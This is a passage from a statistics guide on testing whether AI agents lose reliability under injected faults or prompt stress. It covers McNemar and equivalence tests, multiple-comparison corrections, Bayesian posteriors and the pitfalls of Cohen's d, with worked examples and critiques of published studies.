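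Pairing requires a record of which result belongs to which task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems in each condition but no way to match them across conditions, so it had to base a key comparison on three run-level averages.

With pass/fail scores, only discordant pairs, where the nominal and stressed results differ, provide evidence about the direction of a difference. Suppose an agent passes a task 60% of the time, with or without stress. It has a 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, chance of passing the nominal run and failing the stressed one, and the same chance of the reverse. So if stress has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, however erratic the agent is. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a similar balance in a retest of Claude Opus 5, which rejected 9 of 18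 flawed items the first time and 8 the second. Seven verdicts changed, four away from rejection and three toward it.

Tasks with the same result in both conditions still affect the size of the gap. Ten losses and three gains among 400 tasks would be just as strong evidence of a loss as they are among 40, but the gap would be 1.75 points instead of 17.5.

### McNemar's test on the 40 tasks

McNemar's test treats the 13 discordant pairs as 13 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of three gains or fewer is

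$$\frac{1+13+78+286}{2^{13}} = \frac{378}{8192} = 0.046$$

The four terms in the numerator are the numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2 and 3 gains. Doubling the result to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives the exact two-sided p-value of .092.

The exact test is cautious because the number of gains can only be a whole number. The next possible split, 11 to 2, has a p-value of .022. With 13 discordant pairs, a tester who uses a 5% threshold therefore raises a false alarm only 2.2% of the time. The mid-p version is less cautious because it counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. Subtracting 286/8192 from .092 gives p = .057.

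The chi-squared version uses a bell curve instead of exact coin-toss probabilities. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{49}{13} = 3.77$$

and p = .052. Some researchers apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does this, for example. The correction brings the result close to the exact test, here p = .096.

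A tester could also calculate a confidence interval. The gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors runs from 0.5 to 34.5 points, which excludes zero.

| Method | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | .096 |
| Exact McNemar | .092 |
| Mid-p McNemar | .057 |
| Chi-squared McNemar | .052 |
| Paired t-test | .051 |
| Normal approximation used for the interval | .044 |

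The last method, the interval, differs from the chi-squared test mainly in its standard error. The chi-squared standard error is 9.0 points, calculated on the assumption that there is no gap. The interval uses the spread around the observed gap, which gives 8.7 points, and that small difference moves the result across the 5% line. Simple intervals are also unreliable with so few tasks, so the fact that this one excludes zero is not a good reason to reject the other methods' results. The evidence for a gap is moderate on any of these calculations, and reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would make them misleadingly appear to disagree.

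### Choosing the method in advance

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rates. With 35 to 60 pairs and a 5% threshold, the average rate was 2.1% for the exact test, 3.7% for mid-p and 4.4% for chi-squared. The mid-p rate did not exceed 5% in any combination. The chi-squared rate exceeded 5% fairly often, but its maximum was 5.4%. They recommend mid-p, or chi-squared for anyone who can accept that small excess, and advise against both the exact test and the continuity correction.

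The tests can disagree even on larger data sets. Fagerland and colleagues describe a study of 161 cancer patients in which the chi-squared test gave a p-value of .033 and the exact test gave .053. Kotawala found a similar disagreement when comparing two language models on 10,042 questions, with p-values of .049 and .054 for a difference of 0.46 points.

The same thing occurs in a test of prompt stress. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave models 164 programming problems with different combinations of output format, assigned role and urgent language. When GPT-4o-mini already had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, adding an expert role and moderate urgency lowered its pass rate from 79.3% to 73.2%. The reported odds ratio implies that 18 problems went from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. The paper reports p = .076,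 which matches the exact test, but its printed chi-squared formula gives .0499 and the mid-p test gives .052.

A one-sided test can also change the verdict, and it is legitimate if the tester decided beforehand that only a loss mattered. The exact p-value for the 40 tasks would then be .046 instead of .092. A tester who switches to a one-sided test after seeing .092 doubles the chance of a false alarm.

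Before anyone looks at the results, the plan should state the test, the threshold, whether the test is one-sided, and how many tasks to run. A two-sided mid-p test is a good default when each task has one pass/fail result in each condition.

### Graded scores and repeated runs

For graded tasks, where McNemar's test doesn't apply, the tester can subtract the stressed score from the nominal score on each task and test whether the average difference is above zero. Suppose the scores on six tasks, each graded out of 10, fall by 3, 1, 2, 4, 2 and −1 points under stress, where −1 means a gain. The average loss is 1.83 points.

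A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, 0.70, to get t = 2.61 and p = .048. It assumes that the tasks are independent and that averages from repeated tests would follow a bell curve. The second assumption usually holds well enough with many tasks, but with only six it is reliable only if the differences themselves are roughly bell-shaped.

A sign-flip permutation test assumes that stress has no effect, so each task's nominal and stressed scores are interchangeable. Swapping them reverses the sign of that task's difference. Six tasks have 64 possible patterns of signs, and 6 of these give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed 1.83, so p = 6/64, or .094. Kotawala notes that with pass/fail data, this test is the same as the exact McNemar test.

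The sign-flip test does not require the differences to follow a bell curve, but it tests a stricter hypothesis than "the average gap is zero". Under this hypothesis, stress has no effect, and a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. If stress slightly hurts most tasks and greatly helps a few, the average gap can be zero even though the hypothesis is false. A significant result therefore shows that stress has some effect, but not necessarily that it lowers average performance.

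A bootstrap simulates choosing new tasks. It draws six tasks from the original six with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages form an interval. Here only about 0.5% of draws have an average of zero or less, so the interval easily excludes zero. This overstates the certainty, because six tasks are too few to represent the variety of tasks the tester might have drawn. For the 40-task example, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 35 points.

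The bootstrap's main advantage is that it also works for quantities with no simple standard error, such as the share of performance retained or the average of the worst fifth of tasks. Kotawala recommends it for graded scores generally. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes it as unnecessary for a plain average of many questions, where the ordinary standard error is enough. Either method is reasonable with a few hundred tasks.

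If the tester runs each task several times, the tester first averages the runs for each task and condition. Any of the three methods can then be used on the differences between each task's nominal and stressed averages. A bootstrap should resample whole tasks, keeping each task's nominal and stressed runs together, because runs of the same task are not independent.

### Showing that a gap is small

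Vendors and researchers often want to show that a system loses nothing important under stress. A non-significant test does not establish this, because the study may have been too small or noisy to detect a difference, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*.

Suppose a second fault causes 4 losses and 3 gains in 40 tasks. The gap is 2.5 points and the exact p-value is 1. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −8.5 to 13.5 points, so a loss of 10 points is still plausible.

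An equivalence test begins with a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether a gap at or above the margin can be rejected, and the other does the same for a gain. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. The second fault passes at a margin of ±15 points but not at ±10.

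A non-inferiority test consists of only the first of these tests. It suits most reliability claims because doing better under stress is not a problem. In the example, the tester could claim that the loss is below 15 points, but that bound would reassure few buyers.

The equivalence margin has to be based on how the system is used. For a booking service, it might be the number of extra failures that the support staff can handle. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin before collecting data. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) did so, with a margin of ±5 points in a test with 635 rules. One system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 at that margin. A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 showed equivalence only at ±7 points, so the paper describes that result as near-parity rather than a match.

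Many claims of equivalence have no margin at all. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also provides a formula for the number of tasks needed when the true difference is zero:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of discordant pairs and $m$ is the margin. The value 0.84 gives a non-inferiority test an 80% chance of success. An equivalence test needs 1.28 for the same chance, because the estimate can fall outside either limit, and 0.84 gives it only 60%. Singh's published sample sizes for equivalence are therefore about 28% too low. If 17.5% of pairs were discordant, as with the second fault, and the margin were 5 points, the tester would need about 430 tasks to show non-inferiority and 600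 to show equivalence.

A gap can also be statistically significant but unimportant. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar tests found a significant difference for four models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test at ±10 points. Both results can hold because a McNemar test can detect a gap that is small enough to fall within the equivalence margin.

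### A null test and a stated bound

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether methods for running a model faster make its answers worse. The study set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the run. It also included a control condition that should have no effect, using a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves all output probabilities unchanged. A clear difference in that condition would point to a problem with the experiment. In a reliability test, a run with the fault injector idle provides the same check.

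In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) adapted the method to changes in a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or declining power it doesn't need. The main comparisons used versions of a model trained on medical advice containing different shares of harmful answers. Two of the three question sets each had 30 questions, with six paraphrases per question. Because paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, the bootstrap resampled whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

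In the null test, each of 40 versions answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals, or about 2 of the 40, should exclude zero by chance. The actual counts were 2, 1 and 0 for the three sets of questions. A positive control checked that the method could detect a real change. Training Qwen3.5-9B entirely on harmful advice lowered its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

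When the training data were 75% harmful, the study found no significant change in the model's answers as long as it reasoned before answering. The 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero. Reporting this interval is more informative than reporting "no significant difference", but the margin was not preset. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference when planning the experiments and states that it was not fixed before the measurements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls limits derived from the data "exclusion bounds". They show which effects the data rule out, but readers still have to judge whether the remaining effects matter.

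The ±3 points also leave out variation between server instances. Kaplan ran the 75% version and its comparison version on different instances, and an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between instances. Comparing two sets of answers from one instance can't measure that variation. A null test has to include every kind of accidental difference in the real comparison, including differences in server and day.

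The result also applies only to the conditions tested. With reasoning switched off, the same 75% version scored 30 points below its comparison version.

### Comparing whole distributions of output

Some tests check only whether stress changes an agent's output, not whether the output is correct. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes one that collects several answers to an original prompt and the same number to an altered one. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test then compares how similar the original prompt's answers are to one another with how similar they are to the altered prompt's answers.

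The test pools all the answers, randomly relabels them as original or altered many times, and repeats the comparison each time. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the real one, in which the two sets of similarities differ at least as much as they do under the real labeling. The test shuffles answers rather than similarity scores because scores that share an answer are not independent. The original answers also provide the run-to-run baseline, so ordinary variation in wording doesn't count as an effect.

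In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues gave models a medical question and told them to act in various roles. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" did. ("Child" and "robot from the future" did not, although the researchers expected them to.)

This approach is useful when there is no answer key, or as an early warning that something has changed. It cannot measure a reliability gap, because it does not distinguish better answers from worse ones. If a timeout leads an agent to apologize and then book the right flight, the output changes but the success rate doesn't. The test can also miss serious errors that the similarity measure doesn't detect. For example, the measure may score "Your flight leaves at 9:15" and "Your flight leaves at 19:15" as almost identical. Rauba and colleagues also warn that a non-significant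 result doesn't mean the two distributions are the same.

### Testing many faults at once

A tester who tries 20 faults has 20 chances of a false alarm. If none of the faults has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The tests often share the same nominal runs, so they are not independent. If those runs go unusually well by chance, all 20 gaps will look too large. Sharing runs tends to lower the chance of at least one false alarm, but makes it more likely that several occur together.

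The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of .05 and 20 faults, each fault would need p ≤ .0025. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) divided by five in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, which tested how altered patient descriptions affect treatment advice, and so used a threshold of .01. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. It compares the smallest p-value with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results rather than the chance of having any.

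Suppose five faults have p-values of .004, .011, .020, .041 and .30.

| Method | Thresholds, from smallest p-value to largest | Significant faults |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | .05 for all | 4 |
| Bonferroni | .01 for all | 1 |
| Holm | .01, .0125, .0167, .025, .05 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | .01, .02, .03, .04, .05 | 3 |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Holm is a good choice if one false claim would be a serious problem, as in a safety certificate. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an engineer who wants a list of faults to investigate and can tolerate a few false leads.

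Choosing which comparison to test after seeing the results creates the same problem, even if the tester reports only one p-value. Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's best result with a single constraint to its worst with three, and found p = .004. That comparison was one of 48 possible pairings of a single constraint with a combination of three. A Bonferroni correction for all 48 raises the p-value to .18, although the correction is somewhat too strict because the comparisons overlap. A similar comparison for GPT-4o, with about 25 losses and 4 gains, would remain significant after correction for all 351 pairs of conditions in the study.

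A written plan limits how much correction for multiple comparisons is needed. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of whether models adopt false answers supplied in a prompt, names one comparison as its primary test and labels the others exploratory. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* fixed its 28 main comparisons in writing before the main data collection, and reports Holm corrections both for those 28 and for all 40 tests.

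Checking the results as they arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who adds tasks until p falls below .05 will eventually find a gap even if none exists. Kotawala describes tests that remain valid however often the tester checks the results, but in one case study they required about twice as many questions as a test with a length set in advance.

### A posterior for the gap

A manager may want to know the probability that the loss is more than 5 points. A Bayesian analysis can calculate this probability, which a p-value does not provide. The analysis needs a prior, which describes how plausible each possible gap was before the test. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, an updated set of probabilities.

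For pass/fail pairs, a simple model has three unknown probabilities: that a task is lost under stress, that it is gained, and that its result stays the same. The gap is the probability of a loss minus the probability of a gain. The prior can be a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to adding imaginary tasks in each category to the real counts. With one imaginary task per category, the 10 losses, 3 gains and 27 unchanged results become 11, 4 and 28. The posterior mean gap is then (11 − 4)/43, or 16.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 33.

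The table shows how the answer changes if the tester instead uses earlier results from similar systems as the prior.

| Prior | Average gap | Probability of any loss | Probability of a loss above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imaginary task in each category | 16.3 points | 97% | 91% |
| 60 earlier tasks with 10 losses and 10 gains | 7.0 points | 89% | 64% |
| 20 earlier tasks with 8 losses and 2 gains | 21.7 points | 99.8% | 99% |

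The first row is closely related to the mid-p test. Its 2.9% probability that stress does not lower the success rate is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value of .057. The other two rows depend on whether the earlier systems and faults resemble the new ones. A vendor could choose the second prior and a competitor the third, so the tester should justify the prior before running the test and show the result under at least one reasonable alternative.

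The prior matters less as the data grow. With 400 tasks and the same proportions of losses and gains, the three average gaps would be 17.4, 15.2 and 18.1 points.

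## Cohen's d and other effect sizes

A p-value does not give the size of a gap, so researchers also report an effect size. The gap in percentage points is already one, but many papers add or substitute a standardized effect size, which divides the difference by a measure of how much the scores vary. The best known is Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_N - \bar{x}_S}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_N$ and $\bar{x}_S$ are the average nominal and stressed scores, and $s$ is a standard deviation. A $d$ of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

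The statistician Jacob Cohen popularized d in behavioral research, where scores often have no natural unit. One study may record answers on a 7-point scale and another on a 9-point scale. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains that d lets researchers compare the two results.

### Several values for one gap

The formula leaves open which standard deviation to use. The usual choice is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of scores within each condition:

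$$s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_N^2 + s_S^2}{2}}$$

This version assumes the same number of scores in each condition. In the 40-task example, the two standard deviations are 0.362 and 0.474, the pooled value is 0.422, and d is 0.175/0.422, or 0.41.

For a paired design, the tester can instead subtract the scores task by task and divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives a version of d often written $d_z$. The example has 10 differences of 1, 3 of −1 and 27 of 0. Their standard deviation is 0.549, so the paired d is 0.32.

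The two versions differ because of the correlation $r$ between a task's nominal and stressed scores. If the spread is similar in both conditions,

$$d_z \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The versions agree when $r$ is 0.5. In the example $r$ is 0.16, so the paired d is smaller. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives an illustration with ten people who recognize words 17 milliseconds faster after a related word. Their reaction times vary widely from person to person, but nearly everyone speeds up by a similar amount, so $r$ is 0.95. The pooled d is 0.31 and the paired d is 0.96. A report that gives only "d" therefore leaves readers unsure which version it used.

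| Effect size | Definition | 40-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Gap divided by the pooled standard deviation | 0.41 |
| Glass's Δ | Gap divided by the nominal standard deviation | 0.48 |
| Paired d | Gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences | 0.32 |
| Cohen's h | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_N} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_S}$ | 0.42 |
| Normalized h | $h/\pi$ | 0.13 |
| Cliff's delta | Chance that a nominal score beats a stressed one, minus the reverse | 0.175 |
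| Ratio of discordant pairs | Losses divided by gains | 3.3 |

Cohen's h compares two proportions after an arcsine transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. As a result, the standard error of h depends on the number of tasks and hardly at all on the pass rates, so two gaps with the same h are about equally easy to detect with the same number of tasks.

The ratio of discordant pairs doesn't involve a standard deviation. In the example, a task whose result changed was 3.3 times as likely to be a loss as a gain. Like McNemar's test, the ratio ignores tasks whose results didn't change, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. It is also very imprecise here, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.9 to 19.

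### Why d suits pass/fail scores poorly

For scores such as reaction times, the standard deviation adds information that the average does not contain, but for pass/fail scores, a pass rate of $p$ fixes the standard deviation at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Cohen's d therefore only rescales the gap between pass rates according to where those rates lie. A fall from 99% to 94% has a d of 0.27 and a fall from 55% to 50% has a d of 0.10, although both mean five more failures in every hundred tasks. A tester who wants to give more weight to losses near 100% can use the failure multiplier or log-odds, which are easier to explain.

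The usual translations of d into plain language also fail. Brysbaert notes that a paired d of 0.4 means about two thirds of participants show the effect, which holds when the differences are normally distributed. By the same conversion, the paired d of 0.32 in the example would mean that 62% of tasks got worse under stress, but only 10 of 40 (25%) did. The conversion is wrong here because most of the differences are exactly zero, so they aren't normally distributed.

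Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size?*, notes that statisticians rarely recommend standardized effect sizes for categorical outcomes, partly because these outcomes worsen the usual problems with standardizing. For example, turning a graded score into a pass or fail has much the same effect as measuring it with a very unreliable instrument. If one tester scores an agent on a 10-point scale and another grades the same agent pass/fail, they should therefore expect different values of d.

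### More runs, larger d

The most serious objection to d in reliability testing is that it depends on how many times the tester runs each task. Suppose every task passes 85% of the time nominally and 67.5% under stress, and all runs are independent. With one run per condition, the difference between a task's two scores has a variance of

$$0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.675 \times 0.325 = 0.347$$

and a standard deviation of 0.589. The paired d is 0.175/0.589, or 0.30. If the tester runs each task $k$ times in each condition and averages the results, the variance of the difference shrinks by a factor of $k$. The gap stays at 17.5 points, so d grows with the square root of $k$.

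| Runs per task in each condition | Gap | Paired d if every task has the same gap | Paired d if half the tasks have the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 points | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 17.5 points | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 17.5 points | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 17.5 points | No limit | 1.00 |

The last column describes a more realistic agent. Stress has no effect on half of its tasks and lowers the pass rate on the others from 85% to 50%. More runs still raise d, but only up to the average gap divided by the true spread of gaps between tasks.

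Dividing by the pooled standard deviation avoids the problem only if the tester calculates that standard deviation from individual runs. If the tester used the standard deviation of the task averages instead, d in the same-gap case would rise from 0.42 to 0.94 to 2.10.

The same thing happens in psychology. Brysbaert reanalyzed repeated-measures experiments from two large replication projects. The average d was 0.76 with all the observations the researchers had collected, but would have been 0.24 with a single observation per person in each condition. In another case, where each participant saw 210 words per condition, a 16-millisecond effect had a d of 0.08 by one definition and 0.9 by the other.

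Averaging over repeated runs removes noise, so the same gap produces a larger paired d. This makes the paired d useful for predicting whether a test will detect a gap, but it also means that d depends on the test as much as on the agent. For example, 40 tasks run five times and 200 tasks run once use the same number of runs. If every task has the same gap, the expected t-statistic is about 4.2 for both designs, so the evidence is equally strong, yet d is 0.66 for the first and 0.30 for the second. *Power contours* (2019) discusses this trade-off between the number of participants and the number of trials, and notes that power can stay almost constant when everyone's true effect has the same direction.

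Baguley corrects d for measurement noise by dividing it by the square root of the scores' reliability. This correction fails when every task has the same pass rates, because the only differences between tasks are then noise, so the reliability is zero and the corrected d is infinite. When the reliability is above zero, the tester still needs repeated runs to estimate it, and can use those runs to report the gap itself more precisely.

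### Small samples and wide intervals

In small samples, d is too large on average. The standard deviation in the denominator is itself an estimate, and when it comes out too low it inflates d by more than an equally large error in the other direction would shrink it. Hedges' correction multiplies d by approximately

$$J = 1 - \frac{3}{4\,\mathrm{df} - 1}$$

where df is the degrees of freedom, one less than the number of pairs for a paired d. The correction is 4% for 20 pairs and 2% for 40, which lowers the paired d in the example from 0.32 to 0.31. In the six-task example with graded scores from the section on significance tests, the paired d was 1.06, and the correction reduces it by 16%, to 0.90. Lakens recommends reporting the corrected value, called Hedges' g, since it takes no extra effort.

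The correction removes the average bias but not the uncertainty, which is a much bigger problem with 40 tasks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their own internal representations, used d for readings taken from inside the models and h for the proportions in their self-reports. For two groups of $n$ scores each, its standard errors simplify to

$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4n}}, \qquad SE_h = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

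For the 40-task example, these formulas give a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.86 for d and −0.02 to 0.86 for h. Both formulas treat the conditions as independent groups. For a paired d, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{1/n + d^2/(2n)}$, which gives an interval from 0.00 to 0.64. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a substantial one, and reporting the paired d to two decimal places, as 0.32, overstates the precision of the estimate.

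Results from real studies vary just as widely. Brysbaert shows a collection of studies comparing the vocabularies of older and younger adults, a topic on which few researchers had a theory to defend. Older adults clearly know more words overall, but among studies with about 20 participants, d ranged from −1.5 to 2.5.

### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) repeats Cohen's illustrations. A small effect is about the size of the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and a large one is the size of the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls. Cohen offered the labels for areas in which researchers had little else to judge an effect by.

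Cohen's thresholds for d, which he illustrated with teenage heights, don't show how many failed bookings a company can tolerate. Lakens calls the thresholds arbitrary and notes that a treatment with a d of only 0.1 could still matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. A small d can also matter for an agent that makes payments. If stress lowers its success rate from 99.9% to 99.0%, d is 0.12, below the 0.2 threshold for "small", but failures are ten times as common.

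The labels also have all the weaknesses of the number. For the agent in the earlier table that loses 17.5 points on every task, the effect is small with one run per task, medium with five and very large with 25. A vendor who ran each task once could truthfully call the effect "small", and a critic who ran each task 25 times could call it "very large". Baguley advises against using such labels at all and suggests comparing an effect with other effects instead. A tester could say, for example, that the agent loses six times as many tasks to a missing tool as to a timeout.

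### Three published uses

*RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested language models that explain product recommendations to shoppers. The researchers altered each shopper's purchase history in five ways, such as adding accidental clicks, at five levels of severity. A score from 0 to 1 measured how similar the explanation stayed to the original. The average score fell from 0.533 at the mildest level to 0.524 at the most severe. The paper describes this as a 1.7% decline, statistically significant at p < .05, with a small effect size of d = 0.18.

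The raw figures are easier to judge than d. A loss of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 is tiny by most standards, and the score at the second most severe level was lower still, at 0.517. The d implies a standard deviation of about 0.05, but the paper reports neither the standard deviation nor the number of scores used to calculate d.

That number matters because the evaluation used only 20 shoppers. Each contributed 25 comparisons per model, and comparisons that share a shopper and a product are unlikely to be independent. For a d of 0.18 to reach p < .05, the test needs about 120 paired differences, or 240 scores at each level if the scores aren't paired. The test must therefore have counted individual comparisons (400 at each level across the four models) rather than shoppers. With 20 differences, the same d would have a p-value of about .43. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical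 Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and claims a sample size of a million. Averaging each shopper's scores before testing would solve the problem. The decline might well remain significant, but d would change because averaging changes the standard deviation.

Another test in *RobustExplain* has degrees of freedom that correspond to 2,500 scores, although the paper describes 500 comparisons per model and 2,000 in total. The paper also shows that equal raw differences can give different values of d. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.027 higher than each of two smaller models, which tied at 0.492, but the reported d is 0.42 for one comparison and 0.38 for the other. Rounding can't explain that gap, so the standard deviations must have differed.

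These figures measure how much an explanation changed, not whether it got worse, and even the mildest level was a stressed condition, so none of them is a reliability gap. The method also compares each disturbed explanation with a single original, so it doesn't measure how much explanations vary between undisturbed runs. Some of the difference between 0.53 and a perfect 1 may be ordinary variation in wording.

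Ackerman and colleagues made a better case for a standardized measure when they proposed Cohen's h for robustness tests. They divide it by $\pi$ so that it runs from −1 to 1, and they calculate it separately for each question, comparing the score on the original wording with the average score on its variants. They count an improvement as positive, the opposite of the sign used here. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 have the same size, 0.5. A fall from 1 to 0.8 has a size of 0.295, about twice the 0.141 for a fall from 0.8 to 0.6. They compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions together with their variants.

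With one pass/fail run per condition, each task's normalized h can only be 1, 0 or −1. The average over the 40 tasks is therefore (10 − 3)/40, or 0.175, which equals the reliability gap. Calculating h from the overall pass rates gives 0.13 instead. Ackerman and colleagues also divide the usual thresholds by $\pi$, so "medium" begins at 0.159. The same 80 runs thus show a medium effect if the tester averages h over tasks and a small one if the tester calculates it from the overall rates.

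They also average the absolute values of h, so that gains and losses don't cancel. On factual questions, Llama 3 had an average change of −0.04 but an average absolute change of 0.15, because many answers changed in each direction. The absolute average is useful for finding unstable behavior, but it needs a run-to-run baseline. In the 40-task example, it is 13/40, or 0.325. The repeated nominal runs, with 4 losses and 3 gains, give 0.175 without any stress.

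*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions users about a task and then writes a prompt for them, and tests it with four participants. Prompts contained 42.5% of the recommended elements when participants wrote them alone and 91.3% when they used the system, which gives a pooled d of 9.69 and a paired d of 5.38. For perceived workload, the paired d was the larger of the two, at 3.95 compared with 2.60. With only four pairs, Hedges' correction reduces each of these values by 27%.

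Sankar and colleagues do not base their conclusions on these values. They explain that a d of 9.69 mostly reflects how little the four participants happened to differ from one another, and they refuse to use it to plan a larger study. Their main evidence is that all four participants changed in the same direction. This is sounder because a small denominator can't inflate it, but it is still weak evidence. If the system made no difference, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight, and the study examined many outcomes. The improvement of 49 percentage points, with individual gains between 38 and 60, is more informative than any of the effect sizes.

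### Cliff's delta

Cliff's delta avoids standard deviations altogether. It takes every possible pairing of a nominal score with a stressed score and subtracts the share in which the stressed score is higher from the share in which the nominal score is higher:

$$\delta = P(X_N > X_S) - P(X_N < X_S)$$

This effect size runs from −1 to 1, and a few extreme scores barely affect it. Krishnamachari recommends it as a companion to rank-based tests, which suit skewed measurements such as response times.

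For pass/fail scores, delta has no advantage over the gap because the two are identical. A nominal score beats a stressed one only if the first is a pass and the second a fail, so

$$\delta = p_N(1-p_S) - p_S(1-p_N) = p_N - p_S$$

In the example, delta is 0.175, above the 0.15 that Sankar and colleagues cite as the threshold for a small effect. The gap therefore counts as small, but this label adds no new information about it.

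With graded scores, delta measures how consistently scores in one condition exceed those in the other, not by how much. If an agent scores 8 on every nominal task and 7 on every stressed one, delta is 1, its maximum, and it would still be 1 if every stressed score were zero. Delta also ignores pairing. Suppose ten tasks have nominal scores of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, and each score drops by half a point under stress. Every task gets worse, but delta is only 0.10 because scores vary much more between tasks than between conditions. A tester with paired data could instead report the share of tasks that got worse minus the share that improved, which is 1 here.

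### Where standardizing helps

Lakens gives three reasons for reporting standardized effect sizes: to express results on a common scale, to combine studies and to plan new ones. Each reason is somewhat persuasive, though less so for reliability tests than for psychology.

A common scale helps when scores have different units and no obvious conversion between them. Pass/fail tests don't need one, because percentage points already mean the same thing in all of them. For graded scores, Baguley mentions a simpler alternative, the percentage of the maximum possible score. If the grades of Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues run from 0 to 10, their agents' fall from 8.08 to 3.23 is 48.5% of the scale. A reader can compare that with a fall on a 5-point scale without knowing either standard deviation.

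Standardizing can also reverse a comparison. Baguley describes an attention experiment in which older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53. Because the older adults' reaction times varied more, their d was lower (0.58 compared with 0.83). For the same reason, an erratic agent could look more robust than a steady one even if its performance dropped more under stress.

Cohen's d is sometimes the only option for combining studies. *Crossing effects in the tactile temporal order judgment task*, a meta-analysis, pooled experiments on how crossing the hands affects people's judgments of which touch came first. Some experiments reported the percentage of correct answers, and others reported the slope of a curve. The analysis used the paired d, which can be calculated from a t-value and sample size even when a paper gives no standard deviation. But most of the studies averaged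 many right-or-wrong answers per person, so those with more trials per person would tend to have a larger d for the same effect. Anyone who pools agent tests this way should at least check how many runs each test averaged.

Researchers disagree about which version is right for a paired design. Lakens writes that some want an effect size that doesn't depend on the design and regard the paired d as an overestimate, while others consider differences between individuals irrelevant to the question and prefer the effect size that matches the statistical test. Brysbaert recommends calculating both and using the pooled d for meta-analysis and the paired d for planning. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* treats whether to report a standardized difference at all as a decision for each study.

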